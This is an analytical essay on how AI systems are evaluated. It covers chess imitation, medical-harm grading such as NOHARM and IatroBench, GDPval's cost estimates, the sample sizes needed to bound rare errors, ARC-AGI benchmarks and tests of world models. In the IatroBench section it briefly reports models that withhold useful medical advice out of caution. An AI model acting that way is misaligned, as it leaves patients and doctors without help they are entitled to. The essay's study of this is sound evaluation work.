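Playing whole games also weights errors by their consequences, since a blunder may lose the game. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) prefers full games to best-move accuracy on a fixed set of positions for a similar reason, describing them as more realistic and robust. It rates each model on 32 games against eight engines, which is enough to separate models hundreds of rating points apart, as its best two or three are, but too few to compare models of similar strength.

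### Models that outplay the people they copied

An imitator can also outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to continue written records of Lichess chess games, without giving them the rules or the board position. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training games. The third didn't surpass the players in its training games.

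The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose 100 weak players face a position with one winning move. Forty find it, and the other 60 divide evenly among six blunders. A model that copies the players' frequencies will blunder 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move will find the winning move every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model which chooses each move as often as its players did can't do better than the best of them, because its expected result is an average of theirs. To beat them all, it has to choose the most common moves more often than the players did, which developers achieve by lowering a setting called temperature. The players also have to make different mistakes, because if all 60 made the same one, the model would make it every time. This may be why the third model failed to improve on its players, whose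 moves were less varied.

Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Even then, it chose the move Stockfish ranked best less than 30% of the time. A tester who measured only agreement with Stockfish would have missed how well the model had learned to avoid serious mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say that this improvement comes from removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond its teachers.

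Another drawback of agreement is that nobody knows what a perfect score would be, because people don't always play the same move in the same position. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. Maia-3 improved on the previous best by only 1.2%, and its accuracy on weak players seems to level off at around 50% because their play is so inconsistent.

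Matching individual moves may be the wrong measure even when the goal is imitation. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) built imitations of 16 world champions and found that, with a limited search added, they matched the champions' moves less often but came closer to their overall patterns of play, though by a measure the paper itself proposes.

### When people have to set the costs

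Outside games, there is no engine to measure how bad each error is. Translation researchers, who dealt with this problem earlier than most, have a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which a trained annotator marks each error in a translation and records its type and severity. In a version that Google researchers published in 2021, most minor errors carry a penalty of 1 point, major errors 5, and a passage too garbled to count as a translation 25. A sentence with three clumsy phrases therefore scores better than a fluent one that leaves out a "not".

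The annotator decides which errors are major, but whoever designed the scheme set a major error equal to five minor ones. That ratio can't be right for every use. It might suit a tourist, but a pharmacist would want a wrong dose to count for much more than five minor errors.

Annotators also disagree, and the simplest way to measure this, the percentage of cases in which they agree, can flatter them. Suppose two raters each call 95% of errors minor and 5% grave. If they assigned the labels at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

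κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters can agree 92% of the time and still have a kappa of only 0.16, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Severity grading is especially prone to this combination of high agreement and low kappa because grave errors are usually rare. With more than two grades, a weighted kappa gives partial credit when the raters choose grades that are close together.

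### Grading medical advice by harm

In medicine, a system can also do harm by leaving something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts both kinds of error in 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, with details changed to protect the patients.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion but wanted to continue the treatment. One model advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Another advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Both answers are fluent and sound professional, but the researchers cite the second as an example of a weaker response.

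For each case, the team listed the actions that a doctor or a model might plausibly suggest, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three doctors rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, 7 and 3 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 for actions that could reasonably be taken or left out. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated the potential harm as severe.

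The doctors' ratings were within two points of one another for 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9, which stand for mild, moderate and severe harm, are also within two points of one another. The figure is therefore good evidence that the doctors agreed about what to do, but much weaker evidence that they agreed about how much each action mattered. The rule that severe ratings must be unanimous helps prevent false alarms, but it misses some errors that two of the three doctors thought severe.

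The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested 31 models and compared them with an imaginary adviser that always recommended doing nothing:

| | Severe errors in 100 cases | Cases with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 12 to 15 | 1 in 11.5 (the single best) |
| Always recommends nothing | 29 | 1 in 3.5 |
| Worst models | about 40 | 1 in 4.5 (the single worst) |

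The worst models led to more errors than giving no advice, but every model put fewer patients at risk, because the models' errors tended to fall in the same cases. To calculate an expected loss, somebody has to decide whether two severe errors in one patient's care are twice as bad as one.

Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. A program that picked actions at random would have had 63.9%, so much of the imbalance comes from the list of actions rather than from timid models. The automated grader also often counted a step as missing when the answer implied it without saying it. The excess over chance is still real, and ignoring omissions would be worse than counting them imperfectly, because an adviser that recommends nothing would get a perfect score on a test that counted only bad recommendations.

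Scores on other tests predicted safety moderately at best. Safety correlated at 0.61 with scores on a hard science exam and at 0.64 with a popularity ranking of chatbots, so each left about 60% of the variation in safety unexplained. Safety had no significant correlation with scores on MedQA, a widely used test of medical knowledge.

Wu and colleagues have since revised the study. The newer version, as described in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. The worst gave potentially severe advice in 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Doing nothing still scored worse than every model. The revision also includes a randomised study of 101 doctors, whose treatment plans scored better with help from GPT-5.4. The plans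 would have scored higher still if the doctors had adopted all its suggestions, because the doctors and the model tended to leave out different things.

The revised score counts a severe error as 24 mild errors and a moderate error as 8. The team tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest at which slight changes to the weights left the ranking of models stable. This is a sensible way to keep the ranking from depending on an arbitrary number, but it doesn't show that 24 mild harms are as bad as one severe harm, so the score doesn't measure the expected harm to a patient. The raters also ignored financial costs, so an unnecessary scan that bankrupts someone counts only for its medical effects.

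### Language models as judges of harm

Doctors are expensive, so Wu and colleagues use a language model to check which listed actions an answer contains. The model agreed with doctors about as well (a kappa of 0.80) as the doctors agreed with one another (0.78), but the doctors had already set the severity of each action. No-Harm-Jury uses a jury of language models to judge the harm itself. This would make large tests affordable, but if these models and the tested model were trained on similar material, they may all overlook the same step.

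*IatroBench* (2026), which registered its analysis plan in advance, shows another difficulty. It scored six models separately for harm by omission and by commission, with higher scores meaning more harm:

| Model | Omission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.2 had a lower commission score than Mistral but a higher omission score, which fits the worry that caution can make a model withhold useful advice. But the grader for these figures was also a version of Opus, and Opus had the lowest omission score of the six. Although that score may be accurate, a model is likely to write the kind of answer it would grade as complete, so doctors should check at least a sample of the grades.

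### When a model's work loses to an expert's

Most severity tests concern medicine, but OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Pairs of experts agreed on which piece was better 71% of the time.

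The main result is a win rate. Experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The win rate doesn't measure how bad the model's work was in the other 52.4%, so the team showed other experts work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's and asked how bad it was.

A new expert reviewed the GPT-5 work that had been judged worse than a professional's. About 3% of it was catastrophic, meaning it would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. About 26% was bad but not dangerous, and nearly half was usable but weaker than the professional's. In the remaining 23% of cases, the new expert thought the model's work was better. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so these figures matter mainly as an example of the method.

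The 3% rate of catastrophic failure covers only GPT-5's losing work, so the rate across all its work is lower. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and catastrophic failures made up at most about 1.8% of the total, assuming there were none among the wins and ties. The study didn't grade the professionals' failures in this way, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

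Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate what a firm could save. On average, a professional's work on a task costs $361 and checking the model's version costs $86. Suppose the firm tries GPT-5 once, checks the result, and has a professional do the task whenever the model's work isn't good enough. The average cost is

$86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $306

plus less than a dollar for the model, which saves about $54 per task. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If 1.8% of the work is catastrophic and the checker misses one such failure in ten, the firm will suffer one in about 550 tasks. The saving disappears once a catastrophe costs about $30,000 on average. A firm that writes advertising copy could probably live with that, but a hospital couldn't.

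### How many questions rule out a rare error

The 3% in GDPval was common enough to measure. Errors that happen once in a thousand answers are much harder to measure, and a test may find none only because it has too few questions.

Suppose a system makes a grave error with probability p on each question. Its chance of making none in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

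p ≈ 3/n

To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 questions without a single grave error. Most test sets are smaller than that:

| Test set | Questions | Highest rate still plausible after no grave errors |
|---|---|---|
| NOHARM, original cases | 100 | 1 in 33 |
| GDPval, tasks graded by experts | 220 | 1 in 73 |
| GDPval, all tasks | 1,320 | 1 in 440 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1 in 830 |
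| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1 in 1,440 |
| MMLU | about 16,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

A test can bound the rate of grave errors only with questions on which the system could make one. The largest question sets are therefore less useful for this purpose than they look. In MMLU, for example, hardly any of the wrong answers would hurt anybody if a user believed them.

The questions also have to be independent. The revised NOHARM has 1,100 items because it includes ten variants of each original case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice. A model that fails one version tends to fail the others, and the correlation between results within a case was 0.5 to 0.85. By the standard correction, the 1,100 items therefore carry about as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error.

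A test that allows no grave errors needs at least 3,000 questions, and a good system could easily fail it. A system whose true rate of grave errors is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of passing. To pass four times in five, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 13,000. A tester can allow for some errors by planning a longer test, of about 4,750 questions if one grave error is acceptable and 7,750 if three are. She has to choose the length beforehand, because adding questions until the result looks good makes the bound meaningless.

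Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a slightly more cautious formula and suggest about 10,000 questions for errors this rare. If a person grades each answer for $10, that costs $100,000, and the developer has to pay again whenever the model changes. Experts cost more: at GDPval's $86 per check, even 3,000 tasks would cost $258,000. Automated graders are cheaper, but if one spots only 80% of grave errors, the tester needs 3,750 clean results instead of 3,000.

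### Searching for failures

A tester can save money by looking where failures are likely. She can ask a medical model about children's doses, unusual units and drugs with similar names instead of drawing questions at random, then follow up whenever an answer looks doubtful. If a fatal error occurs once in 100,000 ordinary questions, a service that answers a million questions a day would make it ten times a day on average, yet a random test of 3,000 questions has only a 3% chance of finding it. A targeted search might find it in an afternoon, and the developer could then fix the cause.

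A targeted search for errors doesn't show how often users will meet them. Suppose 40 out of 200 targeted questions produce a dangerous dose. That 20% rate applies to questions the tester chose because she expected them to cause trouble. If one in 10,000 user questions is of this kind, and the AI fails on them at the same rate, they will produce one dangerous answer per 50,000 user questions.

Even this estimate requires the tester to know how common such questions are in real use and to sample from them at random, conditions that a search seldom meets. If she keeps changing her wording until the model fails, the 20% reflects her persistence as much as the model's weakness. A search that finds no failures is just as hard to interpret, since a more skilled searcher might have found some.

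An evaluator can combine the two methods to estimate an overall failure rate. She divides real questions into groups, samples at random within each group but takes more questions from the risky ones, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of use. This is the expected-loss sum again, with groups of questions in place of types of error. It works only if the risky groups contain most of the danger, so she still has to sample the rest.

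The error rate in ordinary use hardly matters for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds one wording that works can send it repeatedly.

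## Tests on tasks unlike the training examples

A model that had memorised all 100 cases in a medical test would make no grave errors on them, but that result wouldn't indicate what it might tell the next patient. To find out whether a system can do more than recall, a tester needs tasks that the system can't solve by recalling or lightly adapting its training examples.

It is hard to know which tasks are unlike the training examples. The developers of the leading models keep their training data secret, and the data include much of the public web. Someone who thinks up a riddle can't check whether a version of it was already online. Even the developer would struggle, because a search for the exact words misses translations and versions with different names. There is also no agreed measure of when a task is close enough to a training example that a model could solve it with only light adaptation.

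Developers can also train a model on imitations of a test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of puzzle benchmarks, describes how. A model invents puzzles like the published ones, solves them, checks the solutions with a program, and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, almost any new puzzle of that type will resemble one it has practised. The foundation believes this happened, by design or by accident, with its first two benchmarks. Their puzzles are grids of coloured cells, which models receive as digits. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't name the benchmark or explain the digits, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. The model had evidently seen such puzzles in training, though this doesn't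 show how much they helped.

Nobody can prove that a task is unfamiliar to a model, so testers instead rule out particular kinds of recall, using four main methods.

| Design | Example | What a good score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions of a known type | An unpublished puzzle in a published format | Recall of the answers | Heavy practice on that type of puzzle |
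| Altered versions of known questions | A familiar sum with new numbers | Recall of the original answer | Recall of a method that fits every version |
| Familiar tasks under changed rules | Addition in base nine | Use of the ordinary procedure out of habit | Whether the system has practised the changed rules too |
| Wholly new tasks | A game with no instructions | Recall of a ready-made solution | Whether the skill extends beyond that kind of task |

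### Unpublished puzzles in a published format

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. One rule might be to remove the top and bottom objects. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official test uses unpublished puzzles, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

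In 2020 the winner of a public contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 scored 53.5%. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a model built to reason at length, then solved 76% of a different unpublished set on a low setting and 88% on a high one (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). The foundation took this as the first sign that a language model could adapt to new tasks instead of retrieving patterns. Models that answer without reasoning step by step still do poorly on these puzzles.

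However, a system with no other abilities can also do well on puzzles in this format. In September 2026, Cognizant reported in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* that a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, had solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Its developers trained it on ARC data alone, and training and testing together took little more than four hours on one chip. On ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but needs more steps per puzzle, it solved about 17%. The public puzzles are somewhat easier than the private ones, so its 76% is not equivalent to o3's. Even so, a good score on coloured-grid puzzles does not establish general intelligence, and the claim that o3 is generally intelligent has to rest on the other things it can do.

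Games released after a model's training cutoff are another source of fresh questions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's cutoff. The training data can't have included a guide to that challenge, but the game is a sequel, and the data may well have included plenty about the original.

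### Altered questions

Altering an old question takes less work than writing a new one, and it allows a direct comparison between the two versions. If a model solves the original but not the altered version, the difference between the versions is a clue to how it solved the original.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned 100 school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates, so that a program could swap the names and numbers. Models tended to do worse on the new versions, though the strongest models' scores hardly changed. Scores fell much more when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. The weakest model lost about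 65 percentage points on problems of this kind, while o1-preview, then the newest reasoning model, lost 17.5.

Subtracting the small kiwis looks like a habit learned from school problems, where nearly every number is there to be used. Pupils learn the same habit, so the mistake is weaker evidence that models think in a peculiarly mechanical way than many readers believed in 2024. The results are also old. Nobody seems to have published scores on these problems for the leading models of 2026, which developers now test on much harder mathematics. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks, and the model couldn't have recalled a proof that nobody had written. A stray remark about small kiwis might still mislead it now and then, but that would now be weak evidence that it can't do mathematics.

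In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA and replaced the right option in each with "none of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. The team argued that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, because the patient hasn't changed. All six models did worse on the altered questions.

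| Model | Original questions | With "none of the other answers" | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38 |

Scores for the other three models, including GPT-4o, fell by 26 to 37 points. The two models built to reason at length lost the least.

Replacing the right option with "none" makes the question harder as well as less familiar. A model originally only had to prefer the right option to the others, but now it has to reject every other option. A doctor asked for the "most appropriate next step" might find the second-best step defensible once the best is gone. If three wrong options remain and a model correctly rejects each of them 90% of the time, independently, it will choose "none" in only 73% of cases (0.9³), even if it would always have picked the right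 option when it was there. Some of the fall in scores could come from this added difficulty, but the study doesn't show how much because no doctors took the altered test.

The comparison between models is better evidence, since all six faced the same change. Llama lost 26 right answers and DeepSeek-R1 lost 6, which is hard to explain unless Llama relied more on recognising the right option. With only 68 questions, the true fall for DeepSeek-R1 could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that such models should not work without human oversight. That was sensible advice about these six models, which their developers have since replaced.

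### Familiar tasks under changed rules

A model can still use a memorised method when a test changes only the numbers, but changing the rules can prevent this. In base nine, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8. When adding 35 and 48, 5 plus 8 is thirteen, which is one nine and four units, so the last digit is 4 and the carry is 1. The answer is 84, whereas a model that uses the usual base-ten method will answer 83.

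*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used 11 tasks of this sort to test GPT-4 and other models of the time. The tasks included arithmetic in unusual bases, chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. The experiment also checked whether the model had understood the new rule. For arithmetic, this meant asking which number comes after a given one. Such a check helps distinguish a model that overlooked an instruction from one that couldn't follow it.

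Even when the models passed the check, they did substantially worse under the changed rules, though in most cases still better than chance. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) summarised the results as showing some ability to solve tasks in the abstract and heavy reliance on procedures that don't transfer. This seems about right for GPT-4, because it didn't fail every changed task, and we would expect it to if it were only reciting.

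A score "better than chance" may not show that a system is using the new rule, because a system that ignores the rule will still get some sums right. Base-nine and base-ten addition give the same digits whenever nothing carries. If a tester draws pairs of two-digit base-nine numbers at random, this happens in about 24% of sums, so a system that always adds in base ten will score about 24%. The tester should leave those sums out, or at least report them separately.

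People are also slower and less accurate in base nine, so a fall in a model's score shows that practice matters for models as it does for people. But a person who understands addition can usually work out the answer with time and paper. GPT-4 had little of either, because it wrote at most a short chain of steps before answering. Later reasoning models can work through many more steps, but a fair test of them would have to use an altered rule that, unlike base nine, isn't a standard textbook topic.

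### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, has no worked examples. It consists of 135 small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell, but has to find out what these do and the aim of the game. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine the tricks of earlier ones.

The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable symbols such as arrows or keys. To test for novelty, they also looked for one program that could solve two games. If it was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This is one of the few attempts to measure unfamiliarity, but it compares the games only with one another, and no outsider can compare them with a model's training data. Only 25 games are public. The foundation keeps the other 110 private and deliberately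 made them different from the public ones.

A model scores well by using few actions. If a human reference player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is (h/a)², up to a cap. Taking twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25%, and the foundation stops a run at five times the human count. Later levels count for more. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a 2025 preview ranked agents by levels completed and allowed up to 96,000 steps in a game. That left agents a lot of room to try everything.

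The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, so a typical person wouldn't score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

| Model | Released or tested | Set-up | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
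| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider's own context management | 99.9% |

The 0.50% comes from the foundation's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best score in March was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, measured against a faster human reference player. Both figures mean that the models could barely play. In a game with five levels, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of that game's score, so a model could reach 0.50% by finishing only the first level at human speed in one game out of 13 and no levels in the others.

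### What each score supports

The standard set-up handicaps these models, so their results in March didn't establish that they couldn't cope with anything new. After each action, it discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only what the model wrote in its reply. When the record grows past 175,000 characters, it also deletes the oldest part. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was working out each game afresh at every move. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in this set-up, but 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products, and they contain no advice about the games, so the lower score was partly due to forgetting.

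Other set-ups do contain advice, so their scores mostly reflect the knowledge of the people who wrote the software. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build software around the models while looking at only three of the public games. With one such package, from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game it had failed without help. On a different game it scored 0% with or without the package. The foundation has also built as much human knowledge as it could into its own set-up, which scores 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

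Chollet makes the same distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, if the tester reports them and the cost.

This is why GPT-6 Astra has two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The 62.7% is the one to compare with earlier models, because all of them were tested under the same conditions. On that comparison, OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% (Sol) to 62.7% (Astra) within a few months, which is a large gain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes up the two set-ups.

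Different kinds of failure could produce a score near 62.7%. Astra would get roughly that score if it finished every level but took 26% more actions than the human reference player on each, since 1/1.26² is about 0.63. It would get 66.7% if it matched the reference player's number of actions on the first four levels of every five-level game but never finished the fifth. Somebody deciding whether to trust Astra with an unfamiliar job would want to know which case was closer to the truth.

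The 99.9% seems the better figure for comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six reasoning effort settings. Astra scored 96.7% with its memory intact and reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort without that memory. With the memory and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of game levels. It kept notes on the positions of objects and the effects of each control, in a shorthand it had made up for the game.

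The scoring counts only actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. A human tester cost about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for finishing. Astra needed less experience than people did to learn the games, but it cost more.

These results strongly undermine the claim that such systems only imitate, if that means they can only recall or lightly adapt what they have seen. A player who has never seen a game and hasn't been told its aim has to discover the rules by acting and then use them. The foundation kept the games private, though it admits a small risk of leaks because it sends them to companies' servers during testing.

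A developer could still have trained a model on thousands of invented games of the same kind, because the format has been public since the preview. The foundation can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so it can't rule this out. Such practice would teach a model how to explore small grid games, but not the rules of the private ones. Astra would then have a real ability, but a more limited one than the score suggests. Testing it on a new format without warning would help show whether its ability is that limited.

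ARC Prize calls the result a step change but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. In April the foundation had argued that models reason well only where they have enough background knowledge and can check their answers exactly, and that efficient adaptation to genuinely new problems was still far off. Astra's scores are strong evidence against the second claim. They aren't evidence against the first, because the games have fixed rules, a definite goal, and an immediate response to every move, which makes answers easy to check. A lawyer or policy adviser, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a judgment was right.

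### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct answer to a new puzzle shows that the solver found some rule that works. It may not be the rule the designer had in mind, and it may stop working on the next puzzle.

ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC format, built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 25% of them. By 2025 o3 was solving about 76%, slightly more than the 73% that people solved at the first attempt. To check whether models were using the intended concepts, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write down the rule along with the answer, then sorted the rules by hand. Some rules expressed the intended idea, some fitted the examples in an unintended way, and some didn't fit the examples at all.

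In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row, and a person described the rule that way. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them by size, and return the second smallest. This fits the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it depends on the arbitrary choice of which digit stands for which colour. It could have failed if the designers had numbered the colours differently.

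About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's, compared with about 7% of people's. This is good evidence that accuracy overstated how often the models had grasped the intended concept. The human figure is uncertain, because the rules for another 19% of people's right answers were missing or too unclear for the team to classify. If all of those were unintended, the human total would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since a careless or vague description doesn't usually mean that someone used a shortcut, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. People also saw pictures while the models saw digits, and nobody has checked what rules people would find if they were given digits.

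A model may not have used the rule it wrote to reach its answer. The team found that the rule and the answer matched in over 90% of the cases they examined, which is useful evidence that the models used their rules but doesn't prove it. The rules also varied between runs. In a smaller test with three runs, only a little over half of the puzzles got a rule in the same category every time.

When the models received the puzzles as pictures, counting only correct grids would instead have underestimated how well they grasped the concepts. With tools for writing code, o3 drew the correct grid in 29.2% of cases but stated the intended rule in 40.0%. It often found the rule but then got the size of the grid wrong or made some other mistake in drawing it.

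All three models are now old, and Astra's results make it hard to believe that current systems can learn only spurious rules, but the method is still useful. A tester can also check for shortcuts like Claude's without asking for explanations, by renumbering the colours at random and seeing whether the answers change. Beger and colleagues report early signs that models relied too heavily on the standard numbering in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which fits what the foundation noticed in Gemini 3.

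### Directions without a map

Written rules don't help with a model that can't explain itself. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination, and a list of turns such as "north, north-west, east". The models became good at producing valid routes between pairs of places they hadn't seen together. This suggests that they had learned the street map, and the team devised tests to check whether they had.

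Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same place. The same turns are legal for both, so a model with a coherent map should permit the same turns to both. If the taxis reach different corners, some turns will be legal for only one of them, and the model should tell the two apart. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a test for the second case, in which the model must give a turn that is legal after only one of the routes a probability above 1% after that route and below 1% after the other. Checking only whether each suggested turn is legal can miss this confusion, because a model that mixes up two corners will still pass whenever the turn it suggests is possible at both.

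The models did badly on these tests. When the team drew the street map that best fitted a model's routes, it looked little like Manhattan. A driver who knows the streets can work around a detour, but when the researchers forced detours at 1% of turns, the share of successful journeys for a model trained on shortest routes fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) makes a strong case against the conclusion that the models had no coherent map. It argues that a map drawn from a model's outputs can contain errors either because the model's internal map is wrong or because the model uses an accurate map badly. Similarly, a person with an excellent street atlas will give absurd directions if she is wrong about where she is. The researchers found a representation of the streets inside the model, and altering it changed the routes, so the model was using it.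 The paper attributes the failures to the parts of the model that track the taxi's position or choose the next turn.

Some earlier work fits this explanation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task with 48 layers instead of 12, because tracking a position takes many steps, and the extra depth improved performance substantially. It also left out journeys that needed longer planning than those in training, so that a failure to plan would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

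The original result is still a warning about reliability. Whatever was inside the models, valid routes in ordinary traffic didn't show that they could handle a closed road, and a taxi company would have needed to test that separately. But the fix depends on why the models failed. If a model has no map, the developer needs different training data, and if it only loses track of its position, a deeper network may be enough.

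The same group made a similar argument about planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be without knowing what force kept them in orbit. Newton's law of gravity gives the same orbits and also applies to tides and falling apples. A model that predicts orbits accurately may therefore have learned something like Kepler's curves, or some cruder pattern, without learning Newton's law.

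The researchers tested how the trained model generalised to a new problem. They trained it briefly on small sets of made-up data, each consistent with a theory, and examined how it filled in cases that the data didn't settle. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should fill them in according to Newton's laws. The orbit model predicted orbits well, but when the team trained it to output forces, the formula that best described its answers made no physical sense and changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

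This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the law, but weaker evidence that the model contained nothing like it. As the taxi dispute showed, brief training on a new kind of output may fail to connect with something the model uses elsewhere. For someone who hopes to apply the model to tides, though, the failure to carry over matters most.

### Failures that the test produced

Tests on hard or unusual tasks can also make a system look worse than it is. The best-known dispute about this concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better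 on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model scored zero, which the researchers took as a sign of a fundamental limit.

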